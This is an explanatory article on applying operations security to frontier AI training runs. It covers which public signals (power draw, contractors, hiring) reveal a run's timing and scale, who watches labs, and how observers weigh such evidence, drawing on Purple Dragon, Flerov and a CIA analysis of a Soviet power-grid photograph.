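# Operations security for frontier AI training: which signals reveal a training run, and how labs can limit them

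## Operations security and frontier training runs: the basics

Operations security (OPSEC) is a process for identifying the facts about an organization that an adversary most needs, finding the observable signs that reveal them, and limiting those signs. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War, and President Ronald Reagan later required it for every federal department and agency with a national security mission. The process exists because an organization can guard a secret well and still reveal it through routine activity that nobody thought to guard, such as a delivery, a flight plan, or a change in working hours.

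Frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have this problem on a large scale. They keep their model designs confidential, but they train the models in buildings that draw as much power as a city, using chips, land and electricity that they mostly buy or rent from others. Much of this leaves a public record that rivals, foreign intelligence services, investors and journalists all have reasons to read.

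### Purple Dragon

By the summer of 1966, the US air war in Vietnam was achieving less than its planners had expected. Troops who swept an area after a B-52 strike found lighter enemy losses than the bombing should have caused. Part of the explanation came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Its analysts had noticed that messages among Chinese forces in North Vietnam kept coinciding with American fighter-bomber raids. When Washington paused the bombing for about five weeks the previous winter, the messages stopped too. According to NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), an official history now partly public, the analysts could match messages to between 80 and 90 percent of the raids. North Vietnamese stations also broadcast warnings before 34 percent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. When General Earle Wheeler,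 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, heard the news, he slammed down his fist and shouted that "we've been penetrated."

Some in the military thought the American forces themselves were the likely source of North Vietnam's advance warning. Spies were the natural suspicion, but North Vietnam could hardly have had enough agents to learn of every operation in advance, and it probably could not read the best American codes. The Joint Chiefs authorized a study under the cover name Purple Dragon. From December 1966 to April 1967, its teams followed three air operations from conception to completion as an enemy would see them, paying as much attention to small details as to large ones.

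Most of the giveaways they found were paperwork and habits. B-52s crossed several civil air traffic control zones on the way to a target, and international rules required them to file flight plans and reserve altitudes in each. The control centers then broadcast the route, altitude and times to every neighboring center. Orders for the fighter-bomber raids went to 120 organizations, some of which issued their own notices that an outsider could tie to a takeoff, according to an official account reprinted by the cryptologic-history blog Station HYPO. By the same account, analysts in an earlier study, in 1965, had already noticed that weather planes gave the bombers away by flying out about twenty hours before them.

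Before every reconnaissance drone mission, one air base sent encrypted messages to another. The Purple Dragon team predicted eighteen of twenty-four missions by studying only the pattern of that traffic, because encryption hid what the messages said but not that they were sent before each flight.

The military put a secure teletype link between the two drone bases within a week of learning about the problem there, and air controllers later received less information about bomber flights. By April 1967, North Vietnamese alerts had fallen from 34 to 5 percent of B-52 strikes, and the average warning had fallen from eight and a half hours to under thirty minutes. The share of drones that came back rose from 35 to 70 percent. The team recommended little for the fighter-bomber raids because enemy radar picked up the planes anyway. It considered changing how refueling aircraft communicated but dropped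 the idea because the change would have complicated refueling without reducing the enemy's warning time much.

These numbers deserve some caution. The B-52 figure counts only alerts from two stations that NSA had identified, so it misses any warnings sent another way, and nobody kept a comparison group of missions without the new procedures. The gains also faded. When later surveys closed one source of information, the enemy usually found another, and the alerts returned. American intelligence learned from documents and prisoners that US troops captured in 1969 that the enemy had at least 4,000 people in South Vietnam intercepting Allied communications, against an earlier estimate of 300. One captured North Vietnamese officer could judge how likely an operation was just from the time since the last one in the same area.

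### Critical information, indicators and the five steps

*Operations Security* (2016), a US military doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, provides the standard definitions of two terms central to operations security. Critical information consists of the specific facts, classified or unclassified, about an organization's intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to plan and act effectively against it. An indicator is a detectable action or piece of open information that an adversary can interpret, alone or together with others, to derive critical information. Anyone who collects indicators is an observer, whether a spy agency, a rival lab, a market analyst or a curious researcher.

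In April 1775 the British governor in Boston planned a secret march to destroy the colonists' military stores at Concord. The march was the critical information, and the indicators were boats that the navy brought ashore and elite troops whom the governor excused from their regular duties. Bostonians drew the right conclusion from these signs, and people in Concord began carting the stores away days before the soldiers set out.

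The boats and the duty roster were typical indicators in that neither was part of the fighting itself. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a guide from the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, which taught the method across the US government, states that the indicators easiest to reach are in support activities such as budgeting, logistics, communications and maintenance. How much an indicator reveals depends on five characteristics, including how sharply it departs from an organization's usual pattern.

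The process has five steps. The examples here are hypothetical ones from AI training.

1. Identify critical information: the few facts whose loss would do real damage. *A lab decides that it must protect the start date of its next large run and the amount of computing the run will use.*
2. Analyze threats: who wants those facts, and what each of them is able to collect. *A rival can buy satellite images and read permit filings; an intelligence service can also recruit a technician.*
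3. Analyze vulnerabilities: go through the activity in order of time, as an outsider would see it, and note what gives the facts away. *The lab finds that a cooling contractor's job advertisement names the site and the month it opens.*
4. Assess risk: weigh the chance and the harm of a loss against the price of preventing it. *Hiding the building would cost more than the secret is worth, but rewording the advertisement costs almost nothing.*
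5. Apply countermeasures, meaning anything that removes, hides or blurs an indicator or makes it harder to collect or interpret. *The contractor advertises for the region without naming a site or a month, and the lab checks whether the date still shows elsewhere.*

In practice, people run several of these steps at once and repeat them, since each countermeasure changes what an observer can see. A sudden change of routine can itself be an indicator, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against drastic changes. The method does not guarantee secrecy. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff told managers that when protection costs too much, they can either accept the loss or cancel the activity.

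OPSEC differs from classification and cybersecurity. Classification marks particular information as secret and restricts who may see it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Operations Security* (1991) states that security programs protect classified information, while OPSEC deals with the generally unclassified evidence around sensitive work. A private lab may have no classified information but plenty of such evidence. Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers and networks, which helps prevent someone from copying a model from a lab's servers. Even if every server is secure, someone could still work out from a power contract when the lab will train its next model.

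The difference also affects who is responsible for OPSEC. Under the same doctrine, the people who plan an operation do this work, and security staff assist them. In a lab, that would mean the people who schedule the runs, buy the power and write the job advertisements, because they create the indicators and know what the lab would give up by changing them.

### What a training run is

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In each step of training, the software divides a batch of text or other data among the chips. Every chip runs its share through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and computes how the parameters should change to reduce it. The chips then combine these changes over a fast network, update the parameters and start the next batch. Because each step has to wait for the combined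 result, the chips work and pause more or less together, thousands of times a day, and one faulty chip can hold up many others. Engineers stay on call throughout, and the system regularly saves a copy of the model so that a breakdown does not erase the whole run's progress.

A run often lasts weeks or months. Its size is usually given as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which comes from a simple product:

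training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds

Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 10^26 in about 29 days. A site with the capacity of 1.4 million H100s would reach the same total in about two days if it used all of that capacity for one run. An observer who knows the size of a site therefore cannot tell how large a run was without also knowing how many chips it used, what share of their peak speed they achieved, and how long it lasted.

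The larger figure is realistic for 2026. In its November 2025 post *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a site of the company now named SpaceXAI, to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The leading sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since, by Epoch AI's count.

The computing equipment at each of the three largest AI data centers can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, first for November, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows at about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at about 824.

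The chips exchange results at every step, so putting them all in one place is easiest. A lab can also spread a run over several sites, but this slows the exchanges and makes the engineering harder. Either way, the lab relies on many outsiders: a utility, builders, makers of chips, cooling and network equipment, and often a cloud company that owns the building. Sometimes the owner is a competitor. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Each of these companies learns something about the lab's plans, and each reports to its own employees, investors and regulators.

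Inference is the computation that answers users once a model is finished. Unlike in training, the parameters no longer change, and each request needs only a small group of chips, which don't have to stay synchronized with the rest. Inference can therefore run at many scattered sites. Its load tends to rise and fall with users' working day, whereas a training run continues through the night. The same chips can do both, however, so an observer who finds a huge data center can tell that a lab could train there, but not whether it is training or serving customers.

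Newer training methods make training even harder to distinguish from inference. After a long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text, labs have it attempt tasks, score the results and adjust its parameters accordingly. Much of this second stage consists of the model generating answers, which is the same work as inference.

### When a run leaves traces

A training run leaves traces long before the computation starts. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the search for land and power starts even earlier. The stages below are in their typical order, though they overlap, and a lab that rents an existing site skips the first ones.

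| Stage | Rough timing | What an observer may find |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of site and power | Before building starts | Land deals, requests to utilities, permit applications |
| Construction | Up to two years | Satellite images, local news, contractors' hiring |
| Fitting out | Final months of building | Chip orders, suppliers' accounts, cooling equipment |
| Preparation of the run | Weeks or months before | Job advertisements, data contracts, smaller trial runs |
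| The run | Weeks or months | Power draw, heat, unusual staff schedules |
| Further training and testing | Weeks or months after | Outside testers, early customers, rumors |
| Release | A single day, then growing use | Announcements, technical reports, demand for inference |

The early stages require no special access. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, then estimates their capacity from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

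The first three stages concern the building and happen once, or once per expansion, while the other four recur with each new model. After a site opens, a lab can train successive models there without new land deals or construction, so an observer who wants to know when a run starts has to rely on the smaller signs in the lower half of the table.

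## What a lab has to protect, and from whom

The first two OPSEC steps are to list the critical information and work out who wants it. For a frontier lab, the list is harder to draw up than it looks because people often confuse three things: the finished model, the techniques used to build it, and the facts about what the lab is doing and when.

### Weights, insights and activity

Weights are the parameters of a trained model, saved in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without doing any research. But the file takes up terabytes, so nobody can memorize it or pass it on in conversation. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based partly on input from 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

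Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning training data. A thief cannot run an insight directly, and needs chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a thief who has these can use the insight in every later model, and many valuable insights can be explained in a single conversation.

Facts about activity, such as *the run starts on March 3* or *the second attempt failed*, help an adversary decide when, where and against whom to act, though they don't help anyone build a model. For example, a spy who hopes to copy the weights gains a lot from knowing which week they will be finished.

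A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Insights are harder to confine because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Facts about its activity spread further, to utilities, builders and landlords outside the lab.

### RAND's study of insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organization RAND, sets out in some detail what it would take to protect algorithmic insights. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and which defenses would stop them. The researchers adjusted the defenses that looked too weak or too strong for the threat.

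Their catalog lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways to obtain an insight, 38 of which come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. Five of the six new ones involve people and what they say or show: drawing an employee out in conversation, learning from former employees, watching or listening from outside the building, bugging a room, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information.

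The study then sets five insight security levels, one for each strength of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, up to roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
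| 4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the crime groups in the same row, but they already have access. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, while the top two would change working life at a lab, with limits on travel and, at level 5, possibly living quarters on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that one could plausibly claim such a system would stop most top-priority operations.

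The ratings come from a small group, only one of whom listed AI research as a specialty. The participants agreed that people are a primary risk. They rated several methods, including using exposed passwords or former employees' knowledge, as feasible even for amateurs. They disagreed about physical defenses such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions. Most of those from the intelligence world thought these defenses were essential against states, but some from cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

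The study identifies four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how simple it is, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it from a system's behavior or other external signs (observability). A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, while the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was easy to notice and copy. Two more properties affect what an insight is worth to a thief: how well it works in other models (transferability) and how long it stays valuable before someone else discovers it or something better replaces it (shelf life). Shelf life can be anywhere from weeks to years.

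Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write far more about techniques than about schedules or sites, but their properties also apply to a start date. A date is very simple information. A utility and several contractors may need to know it roughly, and it is also observable because the start of a run changes how much power a building draws. But a date is sensitive only briefly and reveals little about any other run, so a lab may be able to keep it secret for the few weeks that matter, even if it could never do so for years.

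### The critical information list

The list below is for a large run at a hypothetical lab. The uses and lifetimes are judgments, and a real lab would adjust them to its own plans.

| Critical information | Who would want it | What they could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the run exists | Rival labs, state services, investors | Shift investment, choose which lab to spy on | Until the lab announces the model |
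| Start date | Rival labs, saboteurs | Estimate the release date, time an attack | Until the run ends |
| End date | Thieves of weights, rival labs | Time a theft, prepare a competing model | Until release, and longer if the lab keeps the model private |
| Site | State services | Recruit technicians, sabotage the building | Years, because later runs use it too |
| Scale | Governments, rival labs, investors | Match the investment, tighten export controls or try to get around them | Until larger runs are common |
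| Purpose | State services, rival labs | Judge its military or commercial importance | Until release, or years for secret government work |
| Method | Rival labs | Save computing power on every later model | Weeks to years |
| Intermediate results | Rival labs, investors | Copy what works, buy or sell shares | Usually until release |
| Failures | Rival labs, investors | Avoid the same mistakes, approach unhappy staff | Months, or years for a technical lesson |
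| Planned release | Rival labs, investors | Move their own launch, prepare to copy the model's answers | Until the day itself |

Method is an insight, so it needs the protection that RAND describes. It is on this list because someone might also learn something about it by studying the run's hiring, suppliers or power use. Failures can also belong to both groups. News that a run has collapsed matters for a few months, but knowing *why* it collapsed can save a rival the work of finding out.

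Different adversaries want each of the two dates. A thief who copies the weights halfway through gets a half-trained model, so the end date is usually the one to protect from thieves. A saboteur, including a state that wants to deter a rival's project by damaging it, would rather strike while the run is under way. Either date is much more dangerous if the adversary also knows the site, and more dangerous still if they know the name of someone who works there.

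### What is already public

The existence of a training run is rarely worth keeping secret, because frontier labs train new models all the time and their customers expect it. Exceptions might be a run much larger than the last one, or one for a military customer.

The largest sites are public too. Epoch AI's list already covers Abilene and New Carlisle, so hiding either site now would achieve nothing. Outsiders usually don't know which model a lab is training at a site, how many of the chips the run uses, or when it starts and ends.

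Releasing a model also reveals that the training run took place and roughly when it ended. Some labs publish the run's scale too, although that figure can mislead rivals about the cost of catching up. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on chips and data centers, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

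After these deletions, a typical lab would still want to protect the run's exact dates, the share of a site it uses, its method, its results and failures so far, and the planned release.

### Who is watching

The SemiAnalysis estimate also shows that paid analysts can produce a figure a lab has not published, even with no special powers over the lab, which in DeepSeek's case was in another country. Such analysts sell their work to investors and technology companies. Journalists want a story, and researchers such as those at Epoch AI want the public to understand how fast AI is growing. None of these groups means the lab any harm, but their customers and readers can include people who do. For example, an intelligence service can buy a report on data centers instead of doing all of the research itself.

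Rival labs have narrower aims. They want to know when the next model will come out, how good it will be, and whether they are spending enough to keep up. They try to find out largely through ordinary business, by buying from the same suppliers, interviewing each other's staff and using each other's products, but some of their methods go further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an indictment that the US Department of Justice released in 2025 against a Chinese national who had worked for a major US technology company. The indictment accused him of uploading confidential technical information and leaving to start his own company.

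State intelligence services can do all of this and also draw on secret sources. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a possible top-priority operation in which hackers attack the network, recruiters approach staff at every level, other teams tamper with hardware before delivery, and specialists study the building's power use and radio emissions for clues to the model's design. This scenario is hypothetical, and no government has admitted to running such an operation against a lab. It illustrates why a lab should not assess each source alone, since a state can combine an address from a public map, a technician's name from a social network and a date from a recruited contractor.

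Different threats also require different defenses. Removing a date from a job advertisement may be enough to hide it from a journalist, but will not hide it from an intelligence service that has already recruited the person who wrote the ad.

### Evidence of foreign interest

In September 2026, three US agencies made the broadest public accusation, which concerned distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say they did so in millions of exchanges, partly through intermediaries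 that hid who was asking, and "likely with Chinese government awareness."

The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful. They object to its scale, the breach of the American companies' terms of use, and the extraction of restricted capabilities. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that the company obtained this way.

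The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This apparent error does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact lists.

Distillation works on a model that is already available, so a company can do it without knowing anything about the training run. But it makes the planned release date more useful to know, because a company that relies on a competitor's answers could schedule its own training around the day it can first collect them.

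Other cases involve people. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the suspect was a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in 2025. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and son used to leave the country. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* adds that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges. But as of mid-October, prosecutors had not charged him with spying for a foreign state, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).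 A microphone in a conference room can pick up dates and failures as easily as techniques.

In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities." Not every such applicant is a spy, since people also use false names to get jobs for other reasons. But the labs are clearly worried about spies. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

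Some attackers approach the people around the labs. The security company Proofpoint identified campaigns in which hackers linked to China posed as former US officials and as an Anthropic employee to contact American policy researchers, then tried to get into their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, October 2026). Such researchers may know about a lab's plans, or about export controls under discussion, before either is public.

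None of these cases shows a foreign service looking for the dates or size of a training run, but that is only weak evidence that nobody is looking. Buying a satellite image or reading a permit is normally legal and leaves no victim to report it. Even break-ins can stay private for a long time. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

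A lab's secrets can also leak from the government it shares them with. In December 2026, US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to a New York Times report carried in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). A lab that tells officials when and where it will train therefore has to consider how well they can protect that information.

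## How observers combine small signs into a conclusion

Much of the information a lab leaves in public is harmless by itself. Suppose a utility filing lists a new building's power supply as 140 megawatts, and a supplier's brochure gives the power needed for each chip inside as 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 100,000 chips, a number that neither company published. If the chips are H100s, the formula for training compute then shows that a run of 10^26 operations would take about a month.

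Intelligence services combine small signs systematically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe how analysts build a model of how a military force prepares and operates, then check and correct it against each new observation. The model is likely to match the real force more closely as analysts add information. To judge whether a fact is safe to release, a lab therefore also has to consider what observers already know.

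Few facts fit together as neatly as the two in the example. Usually a sign only makes a conclusion somewhat more likely, and the observer has to decide how much weight to give it.

### What makes a sign useful

US doctrine judges an indicator by five characteristics: signature, association, profile, contrast and exposure. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

A *signature* is the feature that makes an indicator identifiable or makes it stand out. It helps an observer most when it is unique, meaning few other activities could produce it, and stable, meaning it looks the same each time. For example, the chips in a training run pause together at every step, so the building's power draw dips at regular intervals, and that pattern would point to training.

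*Association* is the relationship of an indicator to other information or activities. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, equipment for servicing strategic bombers appears at a fighter base, and an analyst could conclude that bombers are there or on their way. Observers can also draw conclusions from the order of events. If a network supplier's specialists visited a data center shortly before each of a lab's last two runs, another visit suggests that a new run will start soon.

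A *profile* is the sum of an activity's signatures and associations. For a training run, it might include the specialists' visit, engineers on call at night, and weeks of heavy power use. Someone who has followed a lab through several runs may recognize the next one from only part of this profile.

*Contrast* is any difference between the usual profile and current activity. An example is a data center whose power draw falls every night for months while its users sleep, then stays level for a week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call contrasts the most reliable means of detection because they depend on a change from an established profile. Contrasts are also simpler to use, because an observer has to recognize the change but not understand it. However, a large overnight job for a customer or a faulty meter could also explain the level week, so a single contrast may only lead the observer to look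 harder.

*Exposure* is when, and for how long, an observer can see the indicator. A delivery of network cable that blocks the site gate for one afternoon will probably go unnoticed. But if the same trucks arrive before every run, a neighbor could learn to watch for them, even without knowing what they carry.

*OPSEC Indicators*, an appendix to older US doctrine, lists dozens of military examples. Several would fit a data center with little change, such as orders for unusual volumes of supplies by a particular date, urgent calls for maintenance staff, and recalls from leave. It also lists unusually visible security around a project, which draws attention to the project's importance. A lab that puts a new fence around only one of its buildings gives a rival a reason to watch it.

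### Weighing the signs

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a sign: how much more probable the sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For several independent signs, the rule is:

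posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × likelihood ratio 3

The prior odds are the odds before the observer sees any signs, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The numbers in this example are invented. An observer wants to know whether a lab has begun a large run at a certain site this month. The lab begins one there in about one month out of five, so the prior probability is 0.2 and the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The observer then notices three things.

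| Sign | Chance of seeing it if a run has begun | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling contractor moves its technicians to night shifts | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A trade newsletter reports that the site is unusually busy | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Two senior engineers withdraw from a conference | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

The posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25. The observer converts them to a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds, which gives 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69. Together, the signs make a run more likely than not, though each is weak evidence by itself. The night shifts alone would have raised the probability only to 0.43, and the canceled conference talks only to 0.27.

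The ratio depends on both percentages. If the contractor used night shifts every month, they would not help an observer detect a run, no matter how reliably they accompanied one. Uniqueness therefore matters greatly in a signature, and an observer needs a record of ordinary months for comparison.

The prior matters just as much. If the lab began such runs in only one month out of twenty, the same three signs would give a probability of 0.32. The prior probability that a lab is training something is very high, but the prior that its largest run started at a particular site in a given month is low, so an observer needs far better evidence to conclude the latter.

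Real observers rarely know these percentages. A lab may do only a few very large runs a year and rarely announces when they start, so outsiders have few past cases to count. The formula is still useful because using it requires observers to write down their guesses, so colleagues can challenge a particular number.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once the observer knows whether a run has begun, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the newsletter's only source was one of the technicians on the night shift. The two signs then share one cause, the change of shifts, and the newsletter's report adds nothing to what the observer already knew. They have a combined ratio of 3 instead of 6, so the posterior odds fall to 0.25 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.125, and the probability to 0.53.

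The most common error is counting the same evidence twice, because repetition looks like confirmation. Journalists protect their sources, analysts sell conclusions without always showing where they came from, and they all read each other's work. If a newspaper cites Epoch AI's estimate for a site that Epoch AI found through a news report, the newspaper's article does not independently confirm that report.

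Physical signs can share a cause too. A new data center hall increases power use, cooling and staffing whether the lab uses it for training or to serve customers. An observer who counts these as three separate signs of a training run has counted the same hall three times. Often the signs overlap only partly, and the correct combined ratio lies between the strongest sign's ratio and the product of all the ratios.

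### When an expected sign is missing

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose the chip supplier sends a repair team to the site in 80 percent of months when a run begins and in 20 percent of other months. The team would then be absent in 20 percent of months with a new run and 80 percent of those without one, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the observer sees no team, the odds of a new run fall from 1.125 to 0.28, and the probability falls to 0.22, close to its starting value.

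This assumes that the observer would certainly have seen the team. If the observer had only an even chance of noticing it, the ratio for seeing nothing would be 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and the probability would fall only to 0.43. If an analyst did not look, or clouds blocked the satellite's view, the lack of a sighting should not change the probability at all.

A sign can also disappear because someone has suppressed it. *OPSEC Indicators* lists sudden radio silence shortly before an operation as an indicator, along with sudden increases in radio traffic, because both depart from routine.

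### Flerov and the silent journals

The best-known inference from silence in the history of nuclear weapons came from the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov went to train as an air force engineer. He then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work.

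Flerov was right. American physicists had withheld research from publication, and APS News (2024) quotes a 1946 statement that attributes the army's secrecy restrictions to the war. But the silence could have had other explanations, such as physicists moving to other war work, as most had in the Soviet Union. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history from the institute where Flerov had worked, dates the disappearance of open papers on uranium to mid-1940. The United States didn't enter the war until well over a year later, so war work explains the American silence less well.

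Physicists might also have kept quiet as a precaution, even without a government project. Rudolf Peierls, who worked in Britain, later recalled wondering whether to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He published it, and two Soviet physicists used it in their calculation for a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

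Flerov's discovery drew no response from the Americans. Igor Golovin, who later worked as an assistant to the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, said this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. His remark is a distant recollection, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books from a book by Herbert York. The missing response and the missing papers may have had the same cause, in which case they should count as one sign.

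Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Soviet Academy of Sciences' uranium commission, noticed the same silence but reached a different practical conclusion. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes his reply to a question from Soviet military intelligence in May 1942. He wrote that the near-disappearance of Western papers was his only reason to think that others took the work seriously and were pursuing it in secret, but he considered military use during the war very unlikely. The silence was decent evidence of secret work, but it could not show whether a bomb was possible or how long it would take.

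Soviet intelligence had much better evidence on those points. By October 1941 a spy had supplied a report in which a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and estimated how much enriched uranium it would need. In Holloway's account, Moscow did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw intelligence, suspected a trap because the material was too good. He was wrong, but his suspicion was reasonable because a deceiver would also supply a convincing document. That possibility lowers the likelihood ratio of any document that seems perfect.

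In August 1942, military intelligence sent its own material to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war. According to *Атомная эра*, Kaftanov later recalled that this material and a letter from Flerov together led him to propose a nuclear research center. Stalin signed the order on September 28. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter Flerov had addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

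The comparison with AI holds only in part. Open publication was normal in physics before the war, so its end stood out. Frontier labs already keep many of their methods to themselves, so another quiet month from one of them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Silence would mean more if a team that published regularly stopped, though even that would suggest a valuable idea more than the start of a particular run.

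### Reading a censored photograph

In August 1958, Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the power supply of Boston, showed his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a picture from *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. The picture was of the control room of the electricity network in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had several secret nuclear plants. A large diagram of power stations and transmission lines hung on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

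Reeves wanted to know how much power the nuclear plants used because such a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the two men first listed what the diagram might mean. They asked whether it covered the whole region or just one city, whether north was at the top, and whether the dots were switches or transformers. They threw out the improbable answers before looking for facts that would decide between the rest.

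Reeves first identified a hydroelectric station near Perm on the diagram by the layout of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He could then identify the stations connected to it. A British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other, and the diagram showed the same numbers of dots in the right places.

The absence of an expected sign also helped. The technical press had reported two high-voltage lines from a power station in the north to the city of Sverdlovsk, but the diagram showed only one reaching the city's main substation. An anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad, which led him to Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union enriched uranium. Both lines ran to the enrichment plant, and only one continued to the city.

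By April 1959 Reeves had estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. In July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and analysts found his estimate about 10 percent too high, within the margin he had given. The flight also confirmed his account of the substations at a second secret site, near Nizhnyaya Tura. That site turned out to make and store nuclear weapons, which Reeves could not have learned from its power supply. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so analysts could not check his figure for the plutonium reactor there in the same way.

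Reeves started with the photograph, and recalled also using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. He also had pictures from reconnaissance balloons and a second copy of the magazine photograph, cropped a little higher, which showed another substation. He was partly lucky, because he relied heavily on a 1948 report of a Soviet plan to expand the network, and the builders happened to follow that plan.

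He had fewer independent sources than references. All the Soviet articles had passed through censorship, so one deliberate falsehood could have affected many of them. The balloon pictures and the British visitors' reports were valuable because they came from outside that system, and the U-2 flight was valuable because it came after he had committed to a number.

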